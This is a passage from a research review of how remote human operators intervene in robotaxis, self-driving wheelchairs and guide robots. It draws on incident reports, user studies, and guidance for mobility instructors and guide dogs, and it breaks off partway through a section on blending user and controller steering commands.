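The researchers identified one group of scenarios that they had not found in earlier catalogues. The centre's own control room sometimes closes roads, sends traffic through car parks to make room for a longer queue, or suspends all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. An operator would then have to override every user on the site at once, perhaps without knowing the reason. The control room has no direct link to the vehicles, so the operator might also have to work out what a temporary sign means.

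The experts described situations the shuttle might not be able to handle, but nobody tested whether a remote operator would do better. The four categories (animals, objects, other traffic and local control) also leave out problems involving passengers, such as a rider who falls ill or wants to get off early because of the queue.

### What does delay do to advice and to driving?

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) gives the one-way transmission delays that driverless vehicle companies reported to the senator.

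| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Delay makes remote driving harder throughout, because the operator sees the effect of each command only after the signal's full round trip. An operator who sees no response may turn the wheel further and then have to steer back. At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 metres during a round trip at Waymo's usual American delay, and nearly 7 metres at its overseas delay. With May Mobility's worst-case delay in both directions, it would travel 13 metres. Neither company lets agents drive its cars this way, and these distances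 may be one reason. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose operators may drive an occupied car at up to 10 mph, did not supply a figure for its delay.

An operator's advice can be out of date by the time it reaches the vehicle, though a delay need not make the vehicle swerve, because it still steers itself. The risk depends on the question. If an operator says that an object in the road is an empty bag, that will still be right a second later, but "the road is clear" may not be. According to the senator's office, no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes advice dangerous.

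For most advice, the operator's thinking time probably matters more than the operator's location. Moving a Waymo request from an overseas agent to an American one would save about a fifth of a second per exchange, while the participants in Coventry took 13 seconds to respond. The saving matters most when the operator has to give an immediate command, such as a stop.

All seven companies withheld how often their remote staff step in. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often operators step in unnecessarily or fail to step in when needed. Outsiders would also need to know which interventions were unnecessary and how many were missed.

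### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies, including Waymo, assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

A case in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this protection. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, describes the incident (case HWY26FH007). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car stopped and sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"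 The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The senator's office asks whether a slow connection might have given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the bus was already signalling when the car stopped and still signalling when the car drove on, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same thing. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. One guess is that the agent took the moving traffic as a sign that the road was open.

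The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help, probably because rejecting this advice required knowing whether the signals were active, which was the question the car had sent to the operator. A vehicle can check whether a suggested path runs into a wall, but it cannot easily check the answer to a question that its own software could not resolve.

The car was safely stopped when it sent a request for help, and the agent's answer set it moving. This was neither an unnecessary nor a missed intervention in the usual sense. A count of how often operators step in would include it as one more request handled. A passenger could have looked out of the window and corrected the agent if anyone had asked her.

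In another Waymo case, a car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent became involved only after the collision. NTSB records that the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent who waits for a car to request help may have had no chance to prevent the collision, so the case is not clear evidence of a missed intervention.

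### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing, and waited for the answer. With so many signals dark at once, the requests came faster than the agents could answer them.

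In a later filing with California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) put the start of the surge at about 5 p.m. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

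A small excess of requests can produce a long wait. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds to answer each request, or three a minute. If four requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by one car a minute. After an hour, sixty cars are waiting, and the last will wait another twenty minutes. The fan-out formula does not predict this because it uses averages, whereas one power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. An airport could have the same problem if two late flights sent ten wheelchairs towards one crowded ramp.

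Waymo adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service. Many were probably unnecessary because the agent had nothing to add except permission. The queue they created delayed responses to cars that did need help.

Some of the harm fell on bystanders. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car helped delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

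Answering faster would not have solved everything. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, described how some robotaxis were blocking others. When this happens, agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each request separately.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars send fewer requests there. This should shorten queues, but the cars will also cross more junctions without a human check, so the change relies on the company's judgment that most of those checks were unnecessary.

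### Passengers waiting for help

The power cut also affected people inside the cars, but there is much less information about them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported cars "freezing mid-ride", and Local News Matters mentioned stranded riders. The regulator asked Waymo whether the stopped cars had passengers and, if so, how those passengers got out.

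In its reply, Waymo described its general procedures but gave no number. If a car cannot continue, Waymo tells riders to stay seated and buckled in, though they may leave if they think it best. When the software detects an interrupted trip, Waymo's Rider Support team contacts the rider, who can also call the team through the app or the car's screen. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

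Calling Rider Support may not get a rider's car moving. The filing describes Rider Support separately from the agents who answer the cars, and does not explain whether a rider's call moves her car up the queue. A support worker might reassure her promptly while the car's own request goes unanswered. If she then missed her flight, that would still be a missed intervention from her point of view.

An operator deciding which of sixty waiting cars to help first would also need to know who is in each one, because a rider who is blind or has a bad hip could not easily get out at a dark junction and walk home. The regulator defines a stoppage only by how long the car cannot proceed, so a two-minute stop counts the same whether the car is empty or carrying someone who cannot leave.

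## How do users respond when control is taken from them?

Hardly any researchers have studied how users respond when a remote operator overrides them. The closest experiment took place in three care homes near Vancouver, where a researcher used a second joystick to override residents as they drove a powered wheelchair. On the whole, the residents minded stopping more than losing control of the steering. Several said they would gladly hand over the driving when they were tired or the corridor was crowded.

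### A human operator in the care home

Before building a self-driving wheelchair, Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues wanted to find out what kind of help residents would accept, so they had a person play the part of the software (*Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults*, 2014). He stood where the residents would hardly notice him and held a PlayStation controller, whose commands could replace those from the resident's joystick.

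Six women and four men aged 62 to 98 took part. All had mild to moderate cognitive impairment and had trouble walking or wheeling themselves. Five had already failed to get permission to use a powered wheelchair, so the researchers thought a mode without any help was too dangerous to include and compared three others.

| Mode | What the operator did | What the resident still controlled |
|---|---|---|
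| Slow and stop | Slowed the chair within about 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped it within 30 cm | Steering, and speed when clear of obstacles |
| Steer away | Took over within 30 cm of an obstacle and turned the chair, usually without slowing it, until it was about 60 cm away | Steering and speed the rest of the time |
| Automatic | Drove the whole way | Stopping |

In the first two modes, the joystick vibrated when the operator intervened, and a recorded voice announced "Stopping" or "Turning away". Each resident did five tasks: using a lift, parking under a table, reversing into a space between two chairs, driving along a corridor and turning a corner, and getting through an obstacle course. They did every task three times in each mode, for 45 trials per person. After each task they ranked the modes by preference, so the ten residents produced fifty rankings.

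| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer away or slow and stop | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steer away or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or slow and stop | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Residents ranked steering away above both automatic driving and stopping, by margins that chance would not easily explain. The gap between automatic driving and stopping was small enough that it could be due to chance. Each resident contributed five rankings to each row, so one or two people with strong opinions could have shifted the totals considerably.

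Residents least liked the mode that never steered the chair. When the chair stopped in front of a box, the resident still had to find a way around it. One man complained that he had to do this by trial and error, and worried that he would drive into oncoming traffic in the corridor. A woman said of the same mode, "it takes hours to get in here". When the operator steered, the chair kept moving and residents didn't have to find their own way around.

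If airport passengers feel the same, the woman with the bad hip would rather have the operator guide her chair along the handrail than hold it at the top of the ramp. Guiding the chair would override her manoeuvre but still let her continue to the pharmacy.

Steering also had a drawback, because the chair jerked when a resident pushed the joystick one way and the operator steered the other. Two residents noticed this. One of them generally preferred a smooth ride but found the jolts of an abrupt stop informative, because she could tell from them that she was doing something wrong. A passenger with a painful hip might not welcome such jolts.

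Preferences also varied by task, though no difference within a single task was statistically significant. Automatic driving did best in the corridor, a long and repetitive drive that residents make every day, and worst at the table. As the chair approached the table, some residents waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap it, probably because the edge was so close to their knees and fingers. They did this even though the chair was moving very slowly, so a movement that an operator knows is safe can still frighten the user. Even the chair's normal starting speed was only 0.3 metres per second, less than a third of the speed assumed for the airport chair.

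### Her own way, even if it is wrong

The researchers set the destination for every trial, so the operator overrode only manoeuvres and pace. Residents still had opinions about choosing destinations and routes. One man said that an automatic chair would have to let him change his mind about where he was going. Another objected when recorded directions told him to turn, saying "but I do not want to go back that way", and explained that he sometimes liked to go his own way.

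One woman wanted the wheelchair to go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. But she was often confused and disoriented, and admitted that her judgement was not always good. She also thought that a wheelchair should take over from people who were ill, dizzy or wandering, or who lacked judgement.

These opinions are compatible but would be difficult to follow. The operator would have to let her take a wrong turn she had chosen, but correct one she had taken because she was lost. The two turns look identical on a screen. Asking where she is heading would often help, though a disoriented person may still answer confidently.

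Her remarks are also a reason not to dismiss what people say about control because of a diagnosis. Ten people with cognitive impairment were specific and mostly sensible about which help they wanted and when. They sometimes contradicted themselves or couldn't say which mode they preferred, but this became less common over the sessions as they learned how the modes differed.

### Stops that save the user from a collision

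An earlier trial shows why designers keep using stops despite the complaints. Mitchell and colleagues describe NOAH, a wheelchair whose software blocked movement towards obstacles and played spoken directions. Six care-home residents aged 66 to 97 drove it through a maze of styrofoam walls in a basement. With the system switched on, all six had fewer frontal collisions, but those who were already good at avoiding obstacles took longer to finish. The residents also found the stops frustrating, partly because the software blocked them earlier than necessary.

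Engineers in Toronto later tested a similar add-on with a better camera. They drove the chair twenty times towards each of five obstacles: a wall, a walking frame, a cane, a person standing still and a person stepping into its path. The chair stopped every time, and it made no false stops in twenty runs with nothing in the way. The earlier version had missed the wall twice and the cane twice. If the new chair stayed stuck for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggested a way out, such as "try turning left", and the suggestion was right in all forty tests with an obstacle. The test conditions were ideal, with steady indoor light and a speed of 0.16 metres per second, at which a ten-metre corridor takes about a minute.

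Five care-home residents joined the user trial, but only two finished: a 69-year-old with mild cognitive impairment and a 62-year-old with moderate impairment. Each drove an obstacle course five times without the system and five times with it.

| Result | 69-year-old, without and with | 62-year-old, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns without a collision | 80%, 70% | 90%, 100% |
| Right turns without a collision | 10%, 100% | No change reported |
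| Straight stretches without a collision | 60%, 80% | 70%, 100% |
| Spoken directions followed | 77% | 56% |

Both participants had fewer collisions when using the system, although it could not prevent those at the side or back, where it had no sensors. Neither finished the course faster, and the 62-year-old slowed down when the system was introduced, then sped up again. Yet both rated the driving as less demanding. The stops may have reassured them, making the driving feel easier without making it faster.

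Practice is another possible explanation. The engineers had meant to vary the order, but everyone who started with the system dropped out. Both remaining residents used it second, after driving the course five times.

Both residents ignored many of the spoken directions, even though the chair had already stopped and the directions were usually sound. An operator who suggests the lift should likewise expect some passengers to take the ramp instead.

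Whether users welcome an intervention depends partly on whether they needed it. The most experienced driver in the Vancouver experiment said he wouldn't use the chair because it made no difference to him, and the researchers thought he was probably right. Another man was angry when the operator corrected his steering as he reversed into a parking space, which he thought he could do alone, although at other times he was among the participants who most wanted help.

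### Tired, ill or in a crowd

The same man, who had Parkinson's disease, said he had to use the automatic mode to get to the dining room on days when the disease made movement difficult, but "in other times, I want to do it myself". A woman said she would let the chair drive when she was tired or sore. Another would have used the automatic mode "all the time, all day long" and cheerfully called herself lazy.

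People without cognitive impairment make similar exceptions. For *Design Requirements And Challenges For Intelligent Power Wheelchair Use in Crowds* (2021), Zhang, Eberle and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used wheelchairs for an average of 24 years. Most liked the idea of automation but wanted to keep some control. One said a fully automatic chair "will make me feel like a cargo". Another wanted help only when needed, such as when tired.

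How much control a user wants can change, so asking once on a form is not enough. A passenger who has just come off a fourteen-hour flight may want less control than she did on the way out. She may also be less able to say so clearly, which makes a simple way to hand over the driving more useful than a menu of settings.

Five of the 15 interviewees leaned towards more automation in crowds and other complicated places. One expected a chair with shared control to keep stopping, and would rather choose a common route and let the chair follow it. In Vancouver, the man with Parkinson's disease likewise thought an automatic chair would do better where it was "really packed with people".

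Someone who wants control can still let the machine steer through a crowd, because they choose the route and give up only the manoeuvres. The interviewees who wanted this had seen only a video of a simulated chair and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, may have assumed that shared control always means abrupt stops. They might have answered differently after an hour in a chair that steered smoothly.

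Anxious or confused users do not always want more help. In the NOAH trial, users with more anxiety or confusion wanted to keep more direct control of the chair, which surprised the researchers. One explanation is that a chair that moves by itself adds to the confusion. An operator who takes over to calm a hesitating passenger could easily make her more anxious or confused.

Taking over for long periods can also reduce the user's ability to drive. A woman in Vancouver often fell asleep in the automatic mode and worried that she would forget how to drive if she always used it. This matters little on a fifteen-minute ride to a gate, but if someone uses the chair every day, repeated interventions, even helpful ones, could gradually leave them less able to drive without help.

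### What the operator cannot see and the crowd does not know

Users sometimes have a good reason for doing something that looks dangerous. One of the 15 interviewees described steering close to a wall to avoid a child running along the pavement. A collision-avoidance system would detect the wall and steer the chair away from it. An operator could make the same mistake if the child were outside the camera's view. Most interviewees thought it acceptable in principle for the chair to override them for their own safety, but said this could make them uncomfortable or make them lose their trust in it.

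Another interviewee worried that if the chair did something rude that he or she had not intended, people might conclude that "I'm a bad guy." This concern is even stronger with a remote operator, because the crowd can't see who is in control. If an operator swings the woman's chair away from a trolley and into somebody's ankles, she, not the operator, has to apologise.

All 15 wheelchair users had collided with people in crowds, and seven thought the main cause was that pedestrians fail to notice wheelchairs. One singled out airports and railway stations as places where people fall on top of you. Some respond by speeding up, raising the seat or calling out. A few cause a little disturbance in busy places so that people know they are there. When an operator sees a chair accelerate towards a group of people, the driver may be careless, or may be experienced and speeding up to get noticed.

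### Who should speak to the people in the way?

Blind users of guide robots face the same crowds with less information about them. Two studies of the suitcase-shaped robot used at Tokyo's Miraikan museum seem to reach different conclusions about who should deal with people blocking the path.

In *Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025), 13 blind or partially sighted people walked four routes through the museum. In omakase mode (Japanese for leaving a decision to someone else), participants followed the robot. In monitor mode they asked about their surroundings, and in boss mode they gave the robot commands or spoke to bystanders themselves. They could switch modes at any time by saying so.

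When people were standing in the way, 89% of the switches out of omakase mode, in which the robot leads, were to monitor mode, where participants could ask what was wrong. From monitor mode, 89% of the switches were to boss mode, where they could take control. When people were merely walking past, 79% of the switches out of monitor mode went back to omakase, because the path had usually cleared by the time participants had an answer. Participants also tended to let the robot lead once they knew they were in a queue.

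Afterwards, participants rated who should lead each task, from 1 for the robot alone to 7 for the user alone. The median was 6 for asking bystanders something, and ten of the 13 participants chose the user's side of the scale. The median was 5 for alerting bystanders, and seven chose the user's side. Some doubted that the robot could tell a queue from a group of people standing around. Others worried about manners, and one said of robot warnings, "I don't feel I have the right to assert myself that much."

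In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) got a different result with six participants who came once a week for three weeks. When participants dealt with bystanders, they could speak for themselves or press one of two buttons on the robot, which played "Excuse me, please move" or "Excuse me, please help me".

| Participant | Left to the robot, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
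|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 21 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| Woman, 66 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| Man, 69 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 54 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The average rose from 48% in the first week to 77% in the second and then stayed there. The individual figures are based on few events. Judging by the number of alerts and responses, the 21-year-old's drop from 57% to 13% was from four of seven exchanges to one of eight.

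One user had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people, and in the first week he did all the talking himself. He began using the button that made the robot speak when the museum was too noisy for people to hear him. Other users also found that the robot's voice carried better than theirs. An 18-year-old used the button every time because she disliked calling out to strangers.

### Why the two museum studies differ

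The most obvious difference between the studies is the robot's voice. In the 2025 study, an experimenter walked a step behind the robot and spoke for it, and the participants knew this. Leaving a request to the robot therefore meant having another person make it, and somebody who wants to be independent of human helpers might well prefer to say "excuse me" herself. In the 2026 study, the request came from a loudspeaker at the press of a button.

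Familiarity with the robot may also have mattered. Kamikubo and colleagues saw each participant once, and in the first week of the later study, three of the six participants likewise did all or most of the talking themselves. But the other three left more than 80% of it to the robot from the start, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. With groups this small, one more or one fewer shy person could noticeably change the result.

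The researchers also measured different things. The seven-point ratings show who participants thought should lead, while the percentages in the later study show what participants did when they faced a crowd and had a button to press. Opinions and behaviour can differ. However, participants in the later study also came to agree more strongly that the robot should be the one to ask, so their opinions moved in the same direction as their behaviour.

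The two studies' results overlap more than is apparent from the headline numbers. Several participants in the 2025 study said they would use the robot's voice in noisy places, and one thought it would be less embarrassing than calling out. Both studies staged many of the blockages using actors who didn't move until someone spoke to them, so participants had to do something or remain stuck.

Neither result is strong evidence of how users respond when an operator changes the route. The people who pressed the button did not do the speaking, but they did decide that the crowd should move. Hata and colleagues leave open whether users would rather have the robot clear a path or take a longer detour around the crowd. An operator could offer both options.

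### Does familiarity make users give up control?

Participants in the three-week study also learned when to do nothing. The robot announced each obstacle, but they acted on between 24% and 71% of these alerts, depending on the person and the week. The 66-year-old woman worked out that the robot was looking for a way through when it moved backwards and forwards, so she waited. On her first day she could not have known whether it was searching or had broken down.

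In Vancouver, by contrast, the resident who wanted to go her own way preferred the automatic mode after her first session, when she thought of herself as a bad driver. With more experience, she preferred the modes that left her more to do, and said the safety features had made her a better driver. The man with Parkinson's disease gained confidence by testing the steering correction, aiming the chair at obstacles and at staff walking past.

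Familiarity leads some users towards more automation and others towards less. The museum participants came to trust the robot's voice more than their own in a noisy room, while the woman in Vancouver came to trust her own driving. One participant in the 2025 museum study similarly expected users to follow less and command more as they became skilled.

Preferences also shift within a single trip. Rayna Hata says in *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) that choices vary "not just from person to person, but from moment to moment".

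Most airport passengers will never get a third session in a self-driving wheelchair, since they may ride in one only once a year. Operators will therefore mainly meet people who don't yet know what the machine's movements mean. A pause that a regular user would take for an ordinary search may alarm a newcomer. Her distress would be a reason to talk to her, but it wouldn't necessarily mean she wants someone to take over.

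### What robotaxi passengers mean by control

Passengers in a robotaxi start with less control than a wheelchair user with a joystick, but many compare the ride with one driven by a human. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 passengers in China and took 22 rides themselves. Passengers said they felt freer without a driver because they could choose the music, open a window, set the temperature and talk about what they liked without asking permission.

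Human drivers also override their passengers. One woman said that Didi ride-hailing drivers sometimes change the pick-up point because of traffic and ask her to walk further, whereas a robotaxi's pick-up point is fixed. Another passenger liked that the robotaxi would not deliberately take a detour. Fixed stops protect passengers from changes by the driver but can also prevent them from getting out where they want. Passengers complained that these stops, along with very cautious driving, made the service inflexible.

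Some passengers were anxious because they had less control, while others felt safer in a car that obeyed the law, without a human driver who might lose their temper. Deng and He also cite earlier work in which control over the ride mattered more to people's sense of safety at night, and comfort mattered more by day. The interviewees wanted explanations of what the car was doing and better support in an emergency. All of them were under 30, and most had used the same company's cars, so the interviews are weak evidence of how older passengers with mobility problems would feel.

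Passengers valued the absence of a person in the car, which makes it awkward for operators to speak to them. A sudden voice over the loudspeaker reintroduces a human presence, which may be exactly what passengers want in an emergency but may spoil the privacy they liked if the car is only delayed. They valued this privacy even though they knew that cameras were monitoring them and adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

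Blind and partially sighted passengers put more emphasis on having a say in the route. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 of them, in small groups, on a fifty-minute outing around Brisbane in an eight-seat vehicle. A silent human driver simulated the automation. To these passengers, control mostly meant taking part in decisions about detours, delays and new routes. One man imagined the car telling him about an accident ahead and said he would want to ask, "is there another choice?", even in an area he didn't know.

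He could not have checked the answer by looking at the road, so he would have depended on the operator or the software to describe the alternatives honestly. He still wanted to ask, which suggests that an operator shouldn't skip the question merely because the passenger knows less about the traffic. A sighted passenger new to a city is in much the same position.

Some participants also wanted to sit in the driver's seat or feel the steering, including two who didn't expect to drive. But passengers could object to a detour without holding the wheel. Tesla's operators can change the destination, which is the kind of choice these passengers most wanted to share.

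An unwelcome surprise can also affect later trips. The participants were used to trusting drivers they could not see, which several called "blind faith", but one said that after one or two bad experiences he would wonder whether he really needed to go out that day. He was describing his current travel, not an override by a robotaxi operator, but if overrides have a similar effect, the loss A in the threshold formula should include trips that the user later decides not to make.

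### A machine or a stranger?

No operator redirected any of these passengers during the research, and even the Vancouver experiment is an imperfect test of how people respond when one does, because several residents took the operator's interventions for the chair's own. They talked as if the chair were intervening by itself, although the researchers had told them before every driving session that a person was controlling it. They may have forgotten or not understood.

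It is hard to guess whether knowing about the human would have made them more willing to accept it. In another experiment, older adults felt less comfortable in a self-driving wheelchair than when a caregiver pushed them. But the American survey about household robots found that people expected to feel much less in control if a professional drove the robot, unless they trusted that person. Unlike a caregiver, who is usually familiar and within earshot, a remote operator may be an anonymous stranger.

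The Vancouver operator also had an easier job than a remote operator would. He stood near the chair, worked without delay and looked after one person at a time. He knew where each resident was supposed to go because his colleague had just told the resident. Residents might have liked his steering less if it had lagged by half a second or taken them somewhere else.

It would not be hard to test whether riders react differently to a correction when they think a person made it rather than software. Researchers could have an operator make the same gentle correction for every rider, tell half of them that software made it and the other half that a person did, and then ask how they felt. They could also let some riders speak to the operator beforehand. If a minute's conversation made the correction easier to accept, an airport could introduce its operators before the ride instead of after the first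 override.

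## How should an intervention be carried out?

Existing rules for mobility instructors, remote sighted assistants and guide dogs leave most decisions to the traveller. Engineers have also developed ways to correct a user's steering without taking full control. An operator needs both, because an override should be well timed and considerate as well as smooth.

### The instructor at the kerb

Orientation and mobility instructors teach blind and partially sighted people to find their way and cross roads. The *Certified Orientation and Mobility Specialist (COMS) Handbook* from ACVREP, the American body that certifies these instructors, requires candidates to recognise dangerous situations and "intervene as appropriate to ensure student safety". It also requires them to help students travel independently and solve problems themselves. The handbook does not specify a distance or gap in traffic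 at which an instructor must step in.

Orientation and mobility instructors rely on a rule of thumb, which Munro and Stafford (2012) quote in *Transforming Training in Orientation and Mobility* as "being close enough to intervene, but far enough away to not interfere". The right distance depends on the traffic and the student's experience. An instructor who hovers may show a lack of trust and teach the student to depend on help. According to *The Role of the Orientation and Mobility Specialist*, instructors walk behind their students, because a student who can follow somebody no longer has to work out where she is.

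Munro and Stafford tested whether a voice link would let instructors stay further from their students. Two trainee instructors each taught a blindfolded, sighted student for ten lessons. In the first five, they stayed an average of 2.55 feet (about 80 centimetres) away. In the last five, they could speak into the student's earpiece, and the average distance rose to 16.10 feet (nearly five metres), although these lessons took place in a busier area. A third pair without the link stayed about 2.4 feet apart. The study had only these three pairs and did not measure whether the students travelled any better. Still, an operator with a good loudspeaker may also feel less need to be ready to press the stop button. The link was one-way so that students could not keep asking for confirmation, which may suit a lesson, but a robot's passenger has to be able to answer the operator.

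Even experienced observers disagree about when stepping in is necessary. The National Academies' *Team Conflict Survey Results* describes a study at a junction in Charlotte, North Carolina, where a mobility specialist intervened 35 times in about 800 crossings. Twelve members of the research team later watched video clips of all 35 interventions and 51 other events, and rated each pedestrian's decision to cross from 1 (perfectly safe) to 5 (clearly risky). The interventions averaged 3.66, and crossings the researchers had selected as safe averaged 1.69, so the specialist had mostly stepped in at the riskier moments. But 27 of the 35 interventions received at least one "safe" rating, and only one received a 4 or 5 from all twelve raters. Some raters may have missed the intervention on the video.

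To avoid the danger of real crossings, another National Academies study had blind participants stand at the kerb and raise a hand when they would have crossed. A specialist classed each decision as safe, risky or one that would have required an intervention. A wheelchair company could train operators similarly by pausing a recording before the ramp, asking whether they would step in and then showing them what happened.

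Zebehazy, Renshaw and Zimmerman (2021) asked 234 practising instructors, students and university staff where an instructor should stand when supervising a client. The respondents' answers were most alike for a client waiting at the corner and varied more once the client was in the road. There is also most time to talk while the client is waiting.

Instructors leave the judgement of risk to the traveller as far as they can. In *Teaching Street Crossing at Streets and Lanes*, a position paper on crossings without signals, Sauerburger and Wall Emerson (2022) want learners to recognise places where they cannot hear or see traffic early enough, and to know their alternatives there. Troisi and Sauerburger (2022) describe a method for estimating the risk of a crossing, after which students decide whether that risk is acceptable to them. The code of ethics of AER, the instructors' professional association,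 recognises a right to make autonomous decisions and adds, "Only when choices may be harmful will alternative interventions be considered." Almost any crossing may be harmful, so that sentence would let instructors consider intervening at almost any crossing. The teaching documents are a better guide for operators because they separate the facts about a danger, which the instructor can supply, from how much risk the traveller is willing to accept.

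An instructor may let a student make a small mistake because the student will learn from it, but this reason does not apply to an airport passenger. The operator at the ramp has nothing to teach the woman with the bad hip, and if she bumps a trolley, anything she learns will not make up for it.

### Remote assistants who stay silent

Aira connects blind people by video to paid interpreters who describe what the phone's camera shows. Before a road crossing, the interpreters can tell the caller how many lanes there are, whether the crossing is straight or slanted and whether anything blocks either kerb. They do not tell the caller when it is safe to go. Once the caller steps into the road, they stay silent unless the caller has asked them beforehand to report veering, obstacles or the distance to the far kerb.

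Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the Australian charity's mobility specialists, who take calls through the app Be My Eyes. The specialists do not talk to callers who are crossing a road, using stairs or getting on or off public transport, because talking could distract the caller. They provide visual information but do not help callers decide. The app also connects callers with volunteers, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) tells users not to cross the street using the app, because there are "too many variables".

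These services leave the whole decision to the traveller, partly because a volunteer sees only what the phone is pointing at and cannot hold anyone back, and presumably also because the companies want to avoid liability. An operator with a stop button can stop the robot, so they should not simply fall silent when a van approaches.

The operator should still copy the timing of their advice, describing the crowd while the woman is on the level floor rather than starting a conversation halfway down the ramp. How strictly the operator should keep silent depends on what the user is doing. A blind person behind a guide robot may be listening for engines, which a voice could mask. A passenger in a self-driving wheelchair has less to attend to and may find silence more alarming than speech.

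Aira also limits what new staff may do. Interpreters who have not finished navigation training can describe the surroundings, but they tell callers that they are not trained to give directions or help them avoid objects. They can transfer the call to a trained colleague. A wheelchair company could let new operators talk to passengers and stop the chair, but have them pass any steering to someone more experienced.

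### What a guide dog may refuse

Hironobu Takagi, who helps lead the suitcase robot project in Tokyo, explains in The Nippon Foundation's *'AI Suitcase' Robot Guides People With Visual Impairments* that a guide dog can indicate corners and warn of steps, but the person decides whether to turn or go straight.

At a road, a guide dog and its handler have different jobs. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the traffic and commands "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run a red light, and disobeys if crossing is unsafe. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. Pilot Dogs' handler manual, *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), makes the handler responsible for deciding when to enter the street and the dog responsible for evading any car that becomes a threat. The dog may refuse to leave the kerb, stop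 suddenly or take a few steps back.

This veto covers one movement at one moment, and the handler can give the command again once the car has gone. *Obstacles* (2023), also from Pilot Dogs, leaves the next step to the handler too when the pavement is blocked. The dog stops at the kerb, and the handler uses the sound of the traffic, any remaining sight and knowledge of the area to decide whether to walk around the obstacle in the road or turn back and find another route. An operator who followed this example would hold the wheelchair at the top of the ramp while a trolley passed, then release it. Sending the woman to the lift, or back to her gate, would go beyond what a guide dog does.

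A dog is also much quicker than a remote operator. For *GuideNav*, Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 guide dog handlers, four cane users, nine dog trainers and a mobility instructor about what a robot guide would need. They propose that the robot do all its computing on board and act within 100 milliseconds of sensing something, so that it carries out commands such as "stop" promptly. With a quarter-second delay in each direction, a remote operator's response would take at least half a second, five times that limit, even without any time to think. The robot therefore has to refuse suddenly on its own, as a guide dog does. At a kerb, *GuideNav* recommends that the robot stop within one stride of the edge, so that the traveller can feel the edge with a foot and decide when to go. An operator can help with that decision by describing the road, as an Aira interpreter would.

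### Blending two commands

If the operator does decide to steer, the user may be steering too. The simplest way to combine them is *blending*, which takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_auto

Here u_user is the speed and direction the user requests, u_auto is the speed and direction the automatic controller computes, and u is what the chair does. The weight a is the controller's share of the command, from 0 (the user drives) to 1 (the controller drives). It is unrelated to the A in the threshold formula.

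Averaging the user's and controller's commands works well when they are similar, but when they differ it can combine two safe courses into a collision course. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead. The user steers 30 degrees to its left and the controller 30 degrees to its right, each at one metre per second. Either course would miss the pillar. Each has a forward speed of 0.87 metres per second and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. With equal weights (a = 0.5), the opposing sideways speeds cancel, and the chair drives straight at the pillar at 0.87 metres per second.

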